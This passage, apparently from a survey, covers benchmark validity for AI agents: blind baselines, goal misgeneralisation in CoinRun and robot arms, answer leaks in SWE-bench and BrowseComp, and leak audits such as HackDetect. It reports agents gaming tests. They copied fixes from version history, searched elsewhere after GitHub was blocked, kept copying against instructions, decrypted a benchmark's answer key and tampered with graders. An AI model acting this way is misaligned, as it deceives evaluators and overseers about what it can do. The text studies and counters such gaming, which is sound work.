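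The second agent's 85.0% was 13 points higher than the score of a similar agent that started with an empty memory. Comparing it with the first agent's 62.9% would overstate the memory's contribution, because the second agent attempted only journeys that the first had completed. The memory was equally useful for the journey back from the goal to the start, which is hard to explain if it held only a list of turns.

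To test directly for a map, Wijmans and colleagues trained a separate network, the decoder, to draw a floor plan from an agent's final memory, covering only places within 2.5 metres of its path. They scored each drawing by dividing the area it shared with the true plan by the total area that either one covered. The average score was 32.5%. As a control, they moved an untrained agent along the same paths and decoded its memory too, which gave 12.5%. So the agents had learned to record more about the layout than an untrained network would from the same readings. Some of the detail came from the decoder, which could fill in the second wall of a corridor because it had learned what buildings usually look like.

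The same test on sighted agents gave mixed results. The untrained agent's memory produced slightly better maps than the trained agent's on the overlap measure (42.9% to 40.1%), but the trained agent was ahead on another measure of accuracy. Wijmans and colleagues suspect that sight allows simpler strategies, so a sighted agent has less need than a blind one to store a detailed map.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained blind agents in a single building with fixed coordinates. These agents learned nearly perfect shortest paths and did not follow walls. They reached the goal in every run in that building but in no run elsewhere. The agents could memorise the building without sight, so they did not have to learn to explore. The maps appeared only when agents had neither sight nor a familiar layout to rely on.

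### What a blind score leaves open

If an agent scores high without an input, the test did not require that input, but the full agent may still use it. On the five-by-five grid described earlier, an agent with no senses can score 100% by following the fixed route, while the light follower gets the same score by depending entirely on the light.

To find out what an agent relies on, a tester has to change its inputs and see whether its behaviour changes. Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026), in *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, did this with recent navigation agents built on models that process both images and text. The agents' choices were sensitive to the current view, the instructions and the stored images, and did not depend on any one of them alone.

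A low blind score shows that sight matters, but not what the agent uses it for. If the lit goal on the grid moves at random, a blind agent will usually miss it, while an agent that follows the light will find it every time without a map.

### Blind tests of current models

Researchers now run these baselines on general-purpose models, usually by withholding the images instead of training a new blind agent. *EmbodiedBench* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o did as well or better without images on two sets of household tasks in which it chose high-level actions. Tasks that required low-level control of movement depended much more on sight. When an agent only has to choose an action such as picking up a cup, the simulator can handle much of the perception needed to carry it out.

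Agents can also rely on text from the environment instead of sight. In four visual tasks from *VisGym* (2026), including two mazes, the agent normally receives a text message when it makes an illegal move, such as walking into a wall. Every model's average score fell when the testers removed these messages, even though the images still showed whether a move had worked.

Some newer tests are harder to solve without visual input. In *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (2026), a test of planning physical tasks from video, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.0 overall with the visual material and 20.1 without it. Blind models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on the multiple-choice questions. The testers also removed text derived from the videos, so the drop does not measure the value of the images alone. *Lost on Campus* (2026) likewise found that Qwen3.5-27B was near chance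 on most spatial questions without images. Its navigation baselines included random movement and a program that only matched images.

Repeating a blind test helps separate shortcuts from luck. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which tests visual reasoning rather than agents, gave GPT-6 Astra 522 tasks without their images or videos. The model passed 67 at least once in three attempts, but only 4 all three times. If each attempt had been a coin flip, it would have passed about ten of those 67 all three times, so there is little sign of a dependable shortcut.

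A test may contain shortcuts even if a model does badly on it without images, because the model may not have learned to use them. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) therefore recommends training a blind model on part of a test's questions and answers and scoring it on the rest. On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding from video, this training raised a blind model's score by 17.9 points. Removing questions that the method flagged lowered another model's blind score from 44.7 to 32.0.

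## Goals that always sit in the same place: CoinRun, 2018 to 2023

The natural way to check whether an agent has memorised its training mazes is to test it in new ones. In 2018, OpenAI researchers built a video game called CoinRun to make such tests easy. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) objected in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that researchers usually trained and tested game-playing agents on the same levels, and so learned little about how the agents would do on other levels.

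In CoinRun, the agent controls a character that starts at the far left of a level and must reach a coin at the far right. Monsters and other obstacles lie in between, and touching one kills the character. The coin is the only source of reward. A program generates each level from one of about four billion numbers, so testers never run out of new levels.

Cobbe and colleagues trained eight agents on fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels. A ninth agent got a new level every time, about two million in all. They compared each agent's score on its training levels with its score on unseen ones, averaging over 10,000 runs. The gap was large with fewer than 4,000 training levels and still noticeable with 16,000. The ninth agent did best on unseen levels.

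This gap can show what an agent has memorised about particular levels, but not whether it has learned a rule that works in all of them. The same program generated the training and test levels and always put the coin at the far right, so an agent that just ran right and stayed alive earned as much in every level as one that tried to get the coin. Cobbe and colleagues also built a harder variant with coins scattered across the level, where running right would not have been enough, but they used it to measure the same gap and not to find out what the original agents were pursuing.

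### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin in its usual place, then tested them with the coin in a random spot that the character could reach. The agents still dodged the monsters and cleared the obstacles, but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent does badly in a new environment because it competently pursues a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. An agent may get the same low score because it can no longer act sensibly, for instance if it gets stuck or runs into the first monster.

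Langosco and colleagues make the distinction precise by comparing two explanations of an agent's path. The first is that the agent has a goal. They work out how probable the path would be under each possible goal, then average these probabilities, weighting each by how plausible the goal was beforehand. The second is that the agent just follows a fixed rule that turns what is in front of it into a move, and they average over the possible rules in the same way. An agent has misgeneralised its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and its paths there are, on average, more probable under the goal explanation. The probabilities given earlier for the small maze come from this calculation. It quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so the evidence from CoinRun comes from watching what the agents do.

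Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add the condition that the agent must still be capable of pursuing the intended goal, meaning that a little further training or prompting would get it to do so. One of their agents had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and had learned to follow a partner that knew the order. It got stuck when the researchers turned its view upside down, which is a loss of ability. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it skilfully followed that partner around the obstacles and did far worse than an agent moving at random. It kept following even though it could observe that it lost points at each wrong sphere.

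### Which wrong goal?

Moving the coin showed that the CoinRun agents were not heading for it, but they could have been heading either right or towards the wall that had always stood behind the coin. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues let the character pass through the wall. An agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time.

The agent's network also included a critic, which estimated how much reward was still to come. Training used these estimates to improve the agent's choices. The critic's estimates were highest just in front of the wall, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference. So the critic had learned to associate reward with the wall rather than the coin, and the rest of the agent had learned to go right rather than toward the coin.

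Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in three other games:

- In a maze where the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, the agent later went to the corner and ignored the cheese.
- In another maze, the agent had learned to find a yellow line. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it usually went for the gem (89% of the time). This is an error only if the designers cared about shape, and nothing in the training had settled that.
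- In the third game, the agent earned reward by opening chests with keys. It trained with twice as many chests as keys. When keys became plentiful, it went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, and it sometimes tried to collect the pictures of keys it already had.

More recently, researchers have tried to predict which feature an agent will learn to pursue. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find coloured shapes in small mazes, using more than 100 training sequences, and then had them choose between pairs of objects. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of what happened with the yellow gem. Agents trained on one goal and then another often kept a preference for features of the first. A mathematical model with only a few parameters predicted these preferences well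 from the training history, so the learned goal is not arbitrary, at least in small mazes.

### How much variation is enough?

One control is to randomise the goal's position in some training levels. When Langosco and colleagues did this in CoinRun, randomising the coin's position in just 2% of levels made agents run past it much less often. Randomising more levels reduced this further.

Shah and colleagues replicated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory. They varied how far from the end the coin could be, rather than the share of altered levels. Agents trained with the coin always at the end typically ignored coins in the middle of a level. Those trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect it wherever it was.

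This remedy sometimes requires more variation in the levels. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner of the maze, the agent continued to rely on location until the region was quite large. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of levels that separated the true goal from its stand-in, from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary training, agents pursued the stand-in until the share reached about 10% in a game with cheese in the corner and in a version of the keys-and-chests game. In a third game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1% was enough, so designers can't rely on the same share for every game.

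Designers also have to realise that they need to vary the goal's position. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried to find informative levels automatically by using regret, which is the best reward achievable on a level minus the reward the agent gets. If an agent always runs to the corner, its regret is zero when the cheese is there and high when the cheese is elsewhere. If the training software keeps choosing high-regret levels, it will show the agent more and more levels with the cheese out of the corner.

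Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this works in an ideal case. If an agent's worst-case regret is within some margin of the lowest any agent could achieve, its average reward on any mix of the levels is within the same margin of the best possible, however rare the informative levels were in training.

In practice, all the regret-based methods tested worked in the cheese-in-the-corner game when 1% of levels were informative, while ordinary training failed. The most advanced method worked in all three games at every share above zero when it was given the true best score for each level. When it had to estimate that score from earlier attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests game. The software must also be able to produce informative levels, either by generating them or by editing other levels.

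### Coins collected by accident

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, just as the fixed route on the five-by-five grid hits a randomly placed goal 33% of the time. The invisible-coin baseline measures how often this happens when the coin is in the level but the agent can't see it. Only a higher rate with the coin visible is evidence that the agent is looking for it.

Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with the coin at the end earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, which suggests that it collected coins by accident. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin less often than accidental collection would imply, so the coin may have influenced it somewhat. In both studies, raw success would have overstated how well the agent had learned the goal.

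*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) shows how large the exaggeration can be. The standard agent, trained with the coin always at the end, collected it in 59.13% of 50,000 altered levels. A program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right did nearly as well, collecting it in 55.50%.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Lead over random rightward moves | Lead as a share of the coins that random moves missed |
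|---|---|---|---|
| Random rightward moves | 55.50% | – | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points | 8% |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% | 9.92 points | 22% |
| ACE agent | 71.70% | 16.20 points | 36% |

The standard agent's lead is too large to be chance over so many levels, but it doesn't show that the agent was trying to get the coin. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the agent was just better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin visible behind it. Testing the same agent with the coin made invisible would have been a better baseline, because its skill at staying alive would have been the same in both tests.

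The ACE agents use a proprietary method that its developers presented as a solution to goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun. After normal training, the agent explored 50 altered levels without reward information. The method compared what the agent saw there with its training experience and produced two candidate goals, roughly "get to the right" and "get the coin". A person looked at a picture illustrating each and chose the coin. The agent then practised in altered levels, using its own estimate of that goal as the reward. The prudent version skipped the person's choice and pursued the average of the two goals.

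The ACE agent sometimes turned back for a coin that the standard agent ignored, so better survival can't fully explain its results. But it still missed the coin in 28% of levels, and unlike the standard agent, it had trained in altered levels. The method also needs examples of the new situation, so it wouldn't help a designer who hadn't thought of moving the coin.

### Goals and predictions

The agents' high scores did not show what their goals were, and were also weak evidence of a world model. An agent could get through many levels with rules such as "jump when there is an obstacle ahead", which do not require predicting what the jump will do. Langosco and colleagues used a network that had no memory and chose each action from a single image. The critic predicted only future reward, which is much less than predicting what will happen in the game after each action. The network may have contained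 more than that, but reaching the coin did not require it. An agent that runs past the coin could still have a world model, like the planner on the five-by-five grid.

### Robot arms that reach for the old place

The same failure was still common in robot-control models in November 2026. These models move a robot arm based on camera images and a written instruction. Researchers often compare them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting groceries in a basket. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that LIBERO's test tasks are the training tasks with the objects shifted by amounts too small to see. Models that scored over 90% on LIBERO scored as low as zero when the researchers moved the objects further. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing, a model still reached for its usual place and grasped at the air.

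In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six models by swapping the positions of the requested object and another object. Five models almost always closed the gripper at the requested object's old location. The sixth, π0.5, did so most of the time but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts.

This test could not show whether the familiar scene or the instruction sent the arm to the old location, so Zhang and colleagues kept a scene unchanged and asked for a different object in it. Three models still went to the location for the original task. The other three, including π0.5, mostly went to where the newly requested object had been in the training scenes for that object. Scenes can also mislead π0.5. In *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026), its grasps still centred on the object from the training task when it received no instruction.

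π0.5 had not simply lost the ability to find objects. Zhang and colleagues found that the part of its network that processed an object's name still responded to the object's new position. The instruction could affect the arm's movements either through the processing of the image or directly. For a stricter count, they excluded cases where the moved object happened to be in another task's training location, which left 29 successful reaches out of 200. Blocking the route through the image reduced these to zero, while blocking the direct route raised them to 64. In the original scenes, blocking the direct route still left 199 successful reaches out of 200, so the standard test gave almost no sign of the harm this route could do.

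Strengthening the image route and suppressing the direct one, without retraining, raised π0.5's success on a set of tasks with moved objects from 16.6% to 40.8%. Its average on the original tasks fell from 96.7% to 95.2%. With a moved milk carton, successful reaches rose from 0 to 46 out of 50. With barbecue sauce, neither adjustment helped, because the network did not reliably connect the name to the right object. The arm's return to the old place looked the same in both cases, but the model already had the information it needed to reach the object only in the milk task.

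## Answers left within reach of software and web agents, 2025 to 2026

In mazes and games, the designers usually put the cue there themselves, for example by always generating the coin at the far right. Software and web agents work in environments that the designers did not build from scratch. A coding agent typically gets a copy of a real project, including its files and past versions. It often has an internet connection too, so it can reach the open web and package registries, the public stores from which programmers download ready-made code. The answer may be in any of these places without anyone knowing it is there.

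Software and web agents can run commands and search the web, so they can check thousands of files and pages for leaked answers, whereas a game-playing agent could only react to what was on the screen. Researchers often call looking for answers in this way "reward hacking", a term they also use for tampering with the grader.

### How a SWE-bench task is made

The best-documented leaks are in SWE-bench, a family of coding tests made from real bugs in open-source projects on GitHub, a code-hosting site. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the tests work. Each starts from a bug report and the fix that the project later adopted. The test's makers give the agent the bug report and the code as it was just before the fix, but withhold the fix and the checks that will grade the agent's repair. Some checks fail on the old code and pass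 once the bug is gone, while others make sure that nothing else has broken. The agent has to pass all of them.

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, drew on 12 Python projects. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of its problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test from Scale AI, has 731 public tasks in four programming languages.

The solution to every task made this way is already public. It may also be in the project folder, because software projects carry a version history, a record of every saved change. Rewinding a project restores its old files but leaves the later changes in the record unless someone deletes them. An agent can then copy the fix, although a high score is supposed to show that it can repair bugs no one has fixed yet.

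### Ten benchmarks reviewed in 2025

In July 2025, Zhu and colleagues turned their two conditions, task validity and outcome validity, into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. One item requires designers to isolate agents completely from the correct answers. Another recommends checking trial runs for odd patterns that may indicate a shortcut, such as agents that succeed only on the hard tasks.

The review applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven contained shortcuts or impossible tasks, and seven had graders that did not reliably show whether the agent had succeeded. Eight did not disclose known problems, according to *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a summary of the review for a wider audience.

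The review's figure of seven benchmarks combines those with shortcuts, which make scores too high, and those with impossible tasks, which make scores too low, so it is not a count of benchmarks with leaked answers. In OSWorld, a test of computer use, 13 of the 46 browser tasks no longer worked because websites had changed, so the test underestimated one agent's performance by 28 percentage points.

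KernelBench, a test of writing code for graphics chips, left the correct results in the chip's memory, where the agent's program could read them instead of computing them. In CVE-Bench, a test of attacking web applications, one goal was to make an application contact a forbidden server. The grader checked only whether anything had contacted the server, so agents could pass by contacting it themselves. Zhu and colleagues became suspicious because agents passed this part so consistently. After they blocked direct contact, success rates fell by 10%.

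### Poolside's weekend jump

The AI company Poolside found a leak because a score was suspiciously high. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes a model that jumped 20% on SWE-Bench Pro over a weekend of reinforcement learning, to about 64%. That would have put it first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. The model had not improved similarly on other benchmarks, so the team looked at the traces.

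The agent had been searching the version history for changes related to its task and reading the official fix there. This leak in SWE-Bench Pro had been publicly reported the year before. Poolside also found the same leak in similar tests, and deleted the later history from its copies of the tasks.

The agent then tried to find the same projects on GitHub. Blocking the site worked fairly well but caused problems, because the test software needed GitHub to install components and programmers have good reasons to read other projects' code there. With GitHub blocked, the agent looked for solutions in web archives, on another code-hosting site and in package registries, though not all of these attempts succeeded.

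Other companies' agents also did this, including on tasks that weren't made from old bugs. In one task from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line problems, an agent had to work out a player's moves from a video of the text adventure *Zork*. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.4 searched a speedrunning website for the route.

Adams and colleagues conclude that better benchmark design cannot solve the problem alone, because some tasks need internet access and solutions will always be online somewhere. Telling agents not to use online solutions or copy from the version history reduced the copying but did not stop it, and the copying that remained could not be excused by a lack of instructions.

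Agents may also keep looking for leaked answers after a leak has been successfully closed. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave models unseen problems in an environment that could not leak the answers. Nearly every model still searched for them, first in the version history and then more widely across the file system, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui argues that models learn to do this in training environments that leak answers. The Poolside jump fits that explanation, since the training rewarded any repair that passed, including copied ones. But a capable agent might also look for an existing fix because it is stuck, which would explain equally well why the attempts clustered on hard problems.

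### How much the leaks were worth

Score inflation here is the score with the leak minus the score on the same tasks without it. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) compares scores on SWE-Bench Pro before and after removing later changes from the version history. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (June 2026), Jain reported a similar comparison by Cursor, which makes AI coding tools. Cursor removed all the version history and blocked the web, apart from approved package registries.

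| Model | What the testers removed | Score with access | Score without | Inflation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor) | History and web | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | History and web | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Later history | 57.45% | 50.58% | 6.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | History and web | – | – | Under 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Later history | – | – | 3.66 |
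| GPT-5.4 | Later history | – | – | 3.32 |

The two results for Claude Opus 4.6 differ widely, even though Cursor closed off more sources. Jain notes that the size of the gap depends on the prompt, and that telling a model to keep working without stopping led to more attempts to find the answer. The harnesses also differed. Inflation for the same model can therefore vary between tests, so a tester can't measure it once and subtract it from every published score.

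Leaks can also change how models rank. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, Cursor compared 18 combinations of model and effort setting. Composer 2.5 ranked ninth with full access and last without it. Newer Claude models generally gained more from access than older ones, while the GPT models showed no such trend.

An agent that copies a fix may have been able to solve the task without it. Cursor's audit classed 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-Bench Pro as retrieved, or about 55% of all tasks, but blocking access lowered the score by only 14 points. The model could apparently pass about three quarters of the retrieved tasks without looking up the answer. It may have memorised some of those fixes in training, and blocking the web does not remove them.

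A small clue can prompt an agent to search for the answer. In one of Cursor's tasks, an agent couldn't reproduce a bug in a data-processing program because the test computer had a version in which the bug was already fixed. The agent inferred that a fix existed and began looking for it.

Other testers have added their own precautions. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes hiding the version history and blocking GitHub, but warns that more powerful models may find ways around these measures. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes a ban on fetching web pages, even though some bug reports link to pages with useful details. If the testers couldn't disable the commands for reading the history, they counted any run that used them as a failure. This rule is safe but crude, because an agent could fail for a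 harmless look at old changes.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the BrowseComp answers

A test of web search has to give agents access to the web. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online, and Anthropic used it to test Claude Opus 4.6 in a set-up where one agent delegated searches to others. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* reports that on two of the questions, after hundreds of failed searches, the model suspected that such oddly specific questions came from a test. It went through known benchmarks until it identified BrowseComp. It then decrypted the answers, which were online along with the information needed to decrypt them.

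The model then checked the answer with an ordinary search in one case and submitted it straight away in the other. It tried the same approach on 16 more questions but ran into technical obstacles. In four cases, it looked for the benchmark instead of the answer and never gave a usable reply.

Correcting for unintended solutions lowered each score by 0.24 percentage points. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, an improved check flagged 11 such solutions in the multi-agent test. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and the model still got eight right, so the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. In the single-agent test, the improved check flagged three more solutions than the original check had. Anthropic marked these wrong without rerunning the questions, which lowered that score from 83.97% to 83.73%. This may slightly understate the model's ability,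 since it might have answered some of them properly.

The model got the answers even though they were encrypted. Encryption protected them from accidental discovery, but not from an agent that could work out which test it was taking. Anthropic had set no limits on the model's search and did not class its behaviour as an alignment failure.

An agent can also find an answer without suspecting that it is being tested, if someone has posted the questions and answers online. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports some such leakage in every benchmark it examined. Nearly a quarter of the questions in an early medical set had answers that could be retrieved from the web.

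### The Berkeley audit

In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, reported results for an agent that exploited weaknesses in eight benchmarks without solving a single task. According to Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, the agent scored 100% or very close to it on six of them, about 98% on GAIA (a test of general assistants), and 73% on OSWorld.

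The researchers built their agent to find weaknesses, so this shows what was possible, not what the models on the leaderboards did. A model with a high score on the same benchmark may have solved every task it got credit for, but nobody could confirm that from the score alone.

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the team's later paper on its scanning tool, BenchJack, shows that the weaknesses were of different kinds. The team found leaked answers in WebArena, a test of using websites. On SWE-bench Verified, the tool instead made the grader record every check as passed, which is tampering and would work even if no answer had leaked. The team allowed the tool only the information and actions that a model would have in a normal run.

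They also cite a published result in which a model did benefit from a leak. IQuest-Coder-V1's developers claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but the model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the version history.

### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. Its two reasons for abandoning the test did not include the leftover version history.

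The first was faulty grading. Engineers reviewed 138 of the 500 problems, all of which OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Those 82 are about 16% of the full set. The rate among the other 362 could be much lower, since OpenAI had picked out problems that the model struggled with.

In 49 of the 82, the checks required details that the bug report did not mention. One required the repair to contain a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that used another name would fail. In another 26, the checks also tested for features that were not in the bug report. These faults make scores too low. Wang and colleagues say the audit found tests that incorrect solutions could pass, the opposite of OpenAI's main finding.

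The second reason was memorisation. Models train on large amounts of public code, which can include the projects in the test and their fixes. OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three models about each problem, varying its approach over 15 turns. All three, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. Because GPT-5 had the solutions, OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5's prompts didn't reveal too much.

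If a model memorised a fix before the test, isolating the model during the test cannot remove that leak. OpenAI did not estimate how many points memorisation added. A model that can recite some fixes when prompted did not necessarily rely on them when repairing the code.

Faulty grading can also reward memorisation. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the checks required a setting called `edit_only` that the bug report did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the setting and roughly which later version of the software had introduced it. Successes on unfair problems like this are the most suspicious because a programmer who had only the bug report would probably have failed.

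OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement after finding much less memorisation there. In mid-June, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped the test from its coding index because some models had copied fixes from the version history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July, when it estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

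Human reviewers judged 34.1% of the tasks to be faulty. In 9.4% of all tasks, the main fault was weak checks that could pass an incomplete repair. In the remaining faulty tasks, about a quarter of the benchmark, a sound repair might fail because of strict checks or a vague or misleading description. Claude Opus 4.8 failed only 12.9% of all tasks in Cursor's test with full access, so it must have passed nearly half of that quarter even if all its failures fell there. Good guesses could explain some of these passes, but seeing the official fix would have made them much easier.

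Scores on these tests still appear in announcements, sometimes with a warning. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) quotes footnotes in which OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged signs of memorisation. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish its audit results, its precautions against leaks and a second score for any cleaner subset of tasks. OpenAI published its findings on both benchmarks but not its verdicts on individual tasks.

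### When looking it up is fair

Programmers look things up all the time, and an employer would be annoyed if one spent a day on a bug that someone else had already fixed. On this view, an agent that finds the official fix has done its job well, and a test that forbids looking it up measures an artificial skill.

The objection holds when the score is meant to show how well an agent works with everything a programmer would have, and that includes the answer. If a company uses an old version of a program and the new version fixes a bug, finding that fix is the right approach. For this reason, Jain accepts that broad access can be a legitimate part of a test. The objection fails when someone uses the same score to predict how the agent will handle a new bug, because there will be no later version to copy from. It also fails for BrowseComp, which tests the skill of finding obscure facts, because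 a user's own question will not have an encrypted answer key.

Some cases are hard to classify. In another Terminal-Bench task, Poolside's agent had to reconstruct a program that draws an image by simulating light. The agent found a small, well-known program of the same type on the website of the program's author and used it as inspiration, but it was not the solution to the task. Adams and colleagues decline to call this cheating because relating a new problem to a similar solved one is an important part of software engineering.

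To avoid the dilemma, Jain prefers tests made from code that has never been public, so that agents can use their normal tools without finding the answer. Cursor has such a test, CursorBench, but Ganhotra points out that nobody outside the company can check its scores.

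## Finding and measuring leaks: audits, planted answers and repairs

To tell which of a benchmark's scores are wrong, an auditor has to find out whether an agent used a leak and how much its score rose as a result. A list of the benchmark's leaks is not enough, because an agent may never open an answer file it has access to, or may open it, ignore it and solve the task anyway.

In July 2026, Shao and colleagues proposed HackDetect, a method for doing this. It is based on protocol validity, the condition that an agent cannot succeed without the intended capability. The protocol is everything between the task and the score: the environment, the information the agent can reach, the scoring rule, and the evidence that the agent earned its score in the intended way.

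### Exposure, use and credit

HackDetect divides the path to a misleading score into three steps. Exposure means the test gives the agent access to something that can raise its score without the intended capability. Use means the agent obtains or improves its result that way. Credit means the grader rewards the result, so the score overstates the capability.

Each step needs its own evidence because it can occur without the others. AutoLab, a set of 36 research and engineering tasks, includes one where an agent must write a fast program to match records across two tables. The environment contained the expected results, which a program could have returned without matching anything. The agent never read them and wrote a genuine program, so the answers were exposed but not used. An agent might also copy exposed answers but get no marks for them, which would leave its score uninflated.

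A score can also mislead when the agent hasn't exploited anything. In a task from another benchmark, WildClawBench, an agent read a book chapter and stopped without writing the required summary. The grader gave the empty submission full marks.

HackDetect works from the stored records of finished runs. The auditors first set out what the task should measure, what the agent may use and how the grader works. Software then picks out events worth checking, such as the agent reading a private file. A language model examines each event and must cite evidence for exposure, use and credit. Finally, the auditors check these citations against the trace, the submitted work and the grader's output.

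If there is a suitable score without the shortcut, the auditors subtract it from the score with the shortcut to get the score inflation, here called *G*:

*G* = *S*(exploit) − *S*(intended)

The auditors might get *S*(intended) from a rerun of the task after a repair, or from a comparable run that did not use the shortcut. Without it, they can tell that a score is misleading but not by how much.

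### A copied sorting network

A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons that puts any set of numbers in order. Each step compares the numbers in two positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Three numbers can be sorted by comparing positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again. In one AutoLab task, the agent must search for a network that sorts 16 numbers with as few comparisons as possible.

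The task's own information exposes the answer by identifying a known network with 60 comparisons as the best possible, and the construction of that network is public. The agent submitted this construction, and its trace contains no independent search, which is evidence that it used the exposed answer. The grader accepted the network and gave it the full score of 1.0. HackDetect therefore classed the score as misleading.

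The evidence of use is the least direct of the three. The agent may have remembered the network from training instead of looking it up, but that would not show that it can search for networks either. It could conceivably have worked the network out in reasoning that the trace did not record, though it is unlikely to have reached the published construction by chance.

*G* is unknown here because there is no score for the task without the published answer. Shao and colleagues suggest using a new problem whose best solution is not public. If the agent scored 0.7 on a problem of equal difficulty, *G* would be 0.3. If it scored 1.0, *G* would be zero, and the original score would have matched the agent's ability, but only by luck.

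### The audit of 2,385 runs

Shao and colleagues audited 2,385 traces from 15 benchmarks. The two highest rates, 67.0% and 66.7%, look almost the same but measure different things.

The 67.0% is for Frontier Science, OpenAI's set of scientific research tasks, where HackDetect flagged 331 of 494 successful runs. In most of them, the agent had found the paper behind the question and copied its solution. The rates were similar for the two models tested (65.0% for GPT-5.5 and 69.7% for Kimi-k2.6), so the problem probably lies in the test rather than in one model's behavior.

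The 66.7% figure is for AutoLab, where 24 of the 36 tasks contained a leak. Fewer than two thirds of AutoLab's scores were shown to be misleading, because the 24 include the record-matching task, which the agent solved without using the leak.

No other benchmark had a rate above 21.7%. For five benchmarks, the auditors had picked out suspicious runs beforehand, so those rates do not measure how common the problem is.

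HackDetect also makes mistakes. In 53 Frontier Science runs that the researchers labelled by hand, it caught 29 of the 38 in which the agent had copied from a source, and wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 in which the agent had derived the answer itself. It may be better at finding familiar leaks. Where the audit covered every trace in full, 86% of the misleading scores came from answers that the agent could find or recall. Shao and colleagues consider these among the easiest leaks to detect. They rate regularities in how a task is generated as the hardest, because the submitted program can look ordinary.

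The researchers could calculate *G* in five cases, on a scale where 1.00 is the full score.

| Case | *G* | Source of the comparison score |
|---|---|---|
| Full marks for an empty summary (WildClawBench) | 1.00 | Rescoring after a check that the submission was valid |
| Loophole in the grading (EdgeBench) | 0.859 | Figures from the benchmark's makers |
| Hidden targets worked out from feedback (EdgeBench) | 0.835 | Figures from the benchmark's makers |
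| Variable order that reveals cause and effect | 0.621 | The same task without the revealing order |
| Solutions copied from papers (Frontier Science) | 0.447 | Runs that did not closely follow the source |

These are the cases with a usable comparison score, so they are not a random sample. The researchers built the case with the revealing variable order, described earlier, as a probe. In the Frontier Science case, runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850, and the rest averaged 0.403. Some of that gap may not be due to the leak, because an agent persistent enough to find the paper might also have done better without it.

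The version-history and web leaks described earlier inflated scores by at most about 21 points out of 100, or 0.21 on this scale. Those earlier figures are compatible with the figures here because they were averaged over whole benchmarks, while the figures here cover single tasks or selected groups of runs. For example, a leak that adds 1.00 to the score on each of two tasks out of a hundred raises the benchmark's average by only 0.02.

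### Three audits of Cybench

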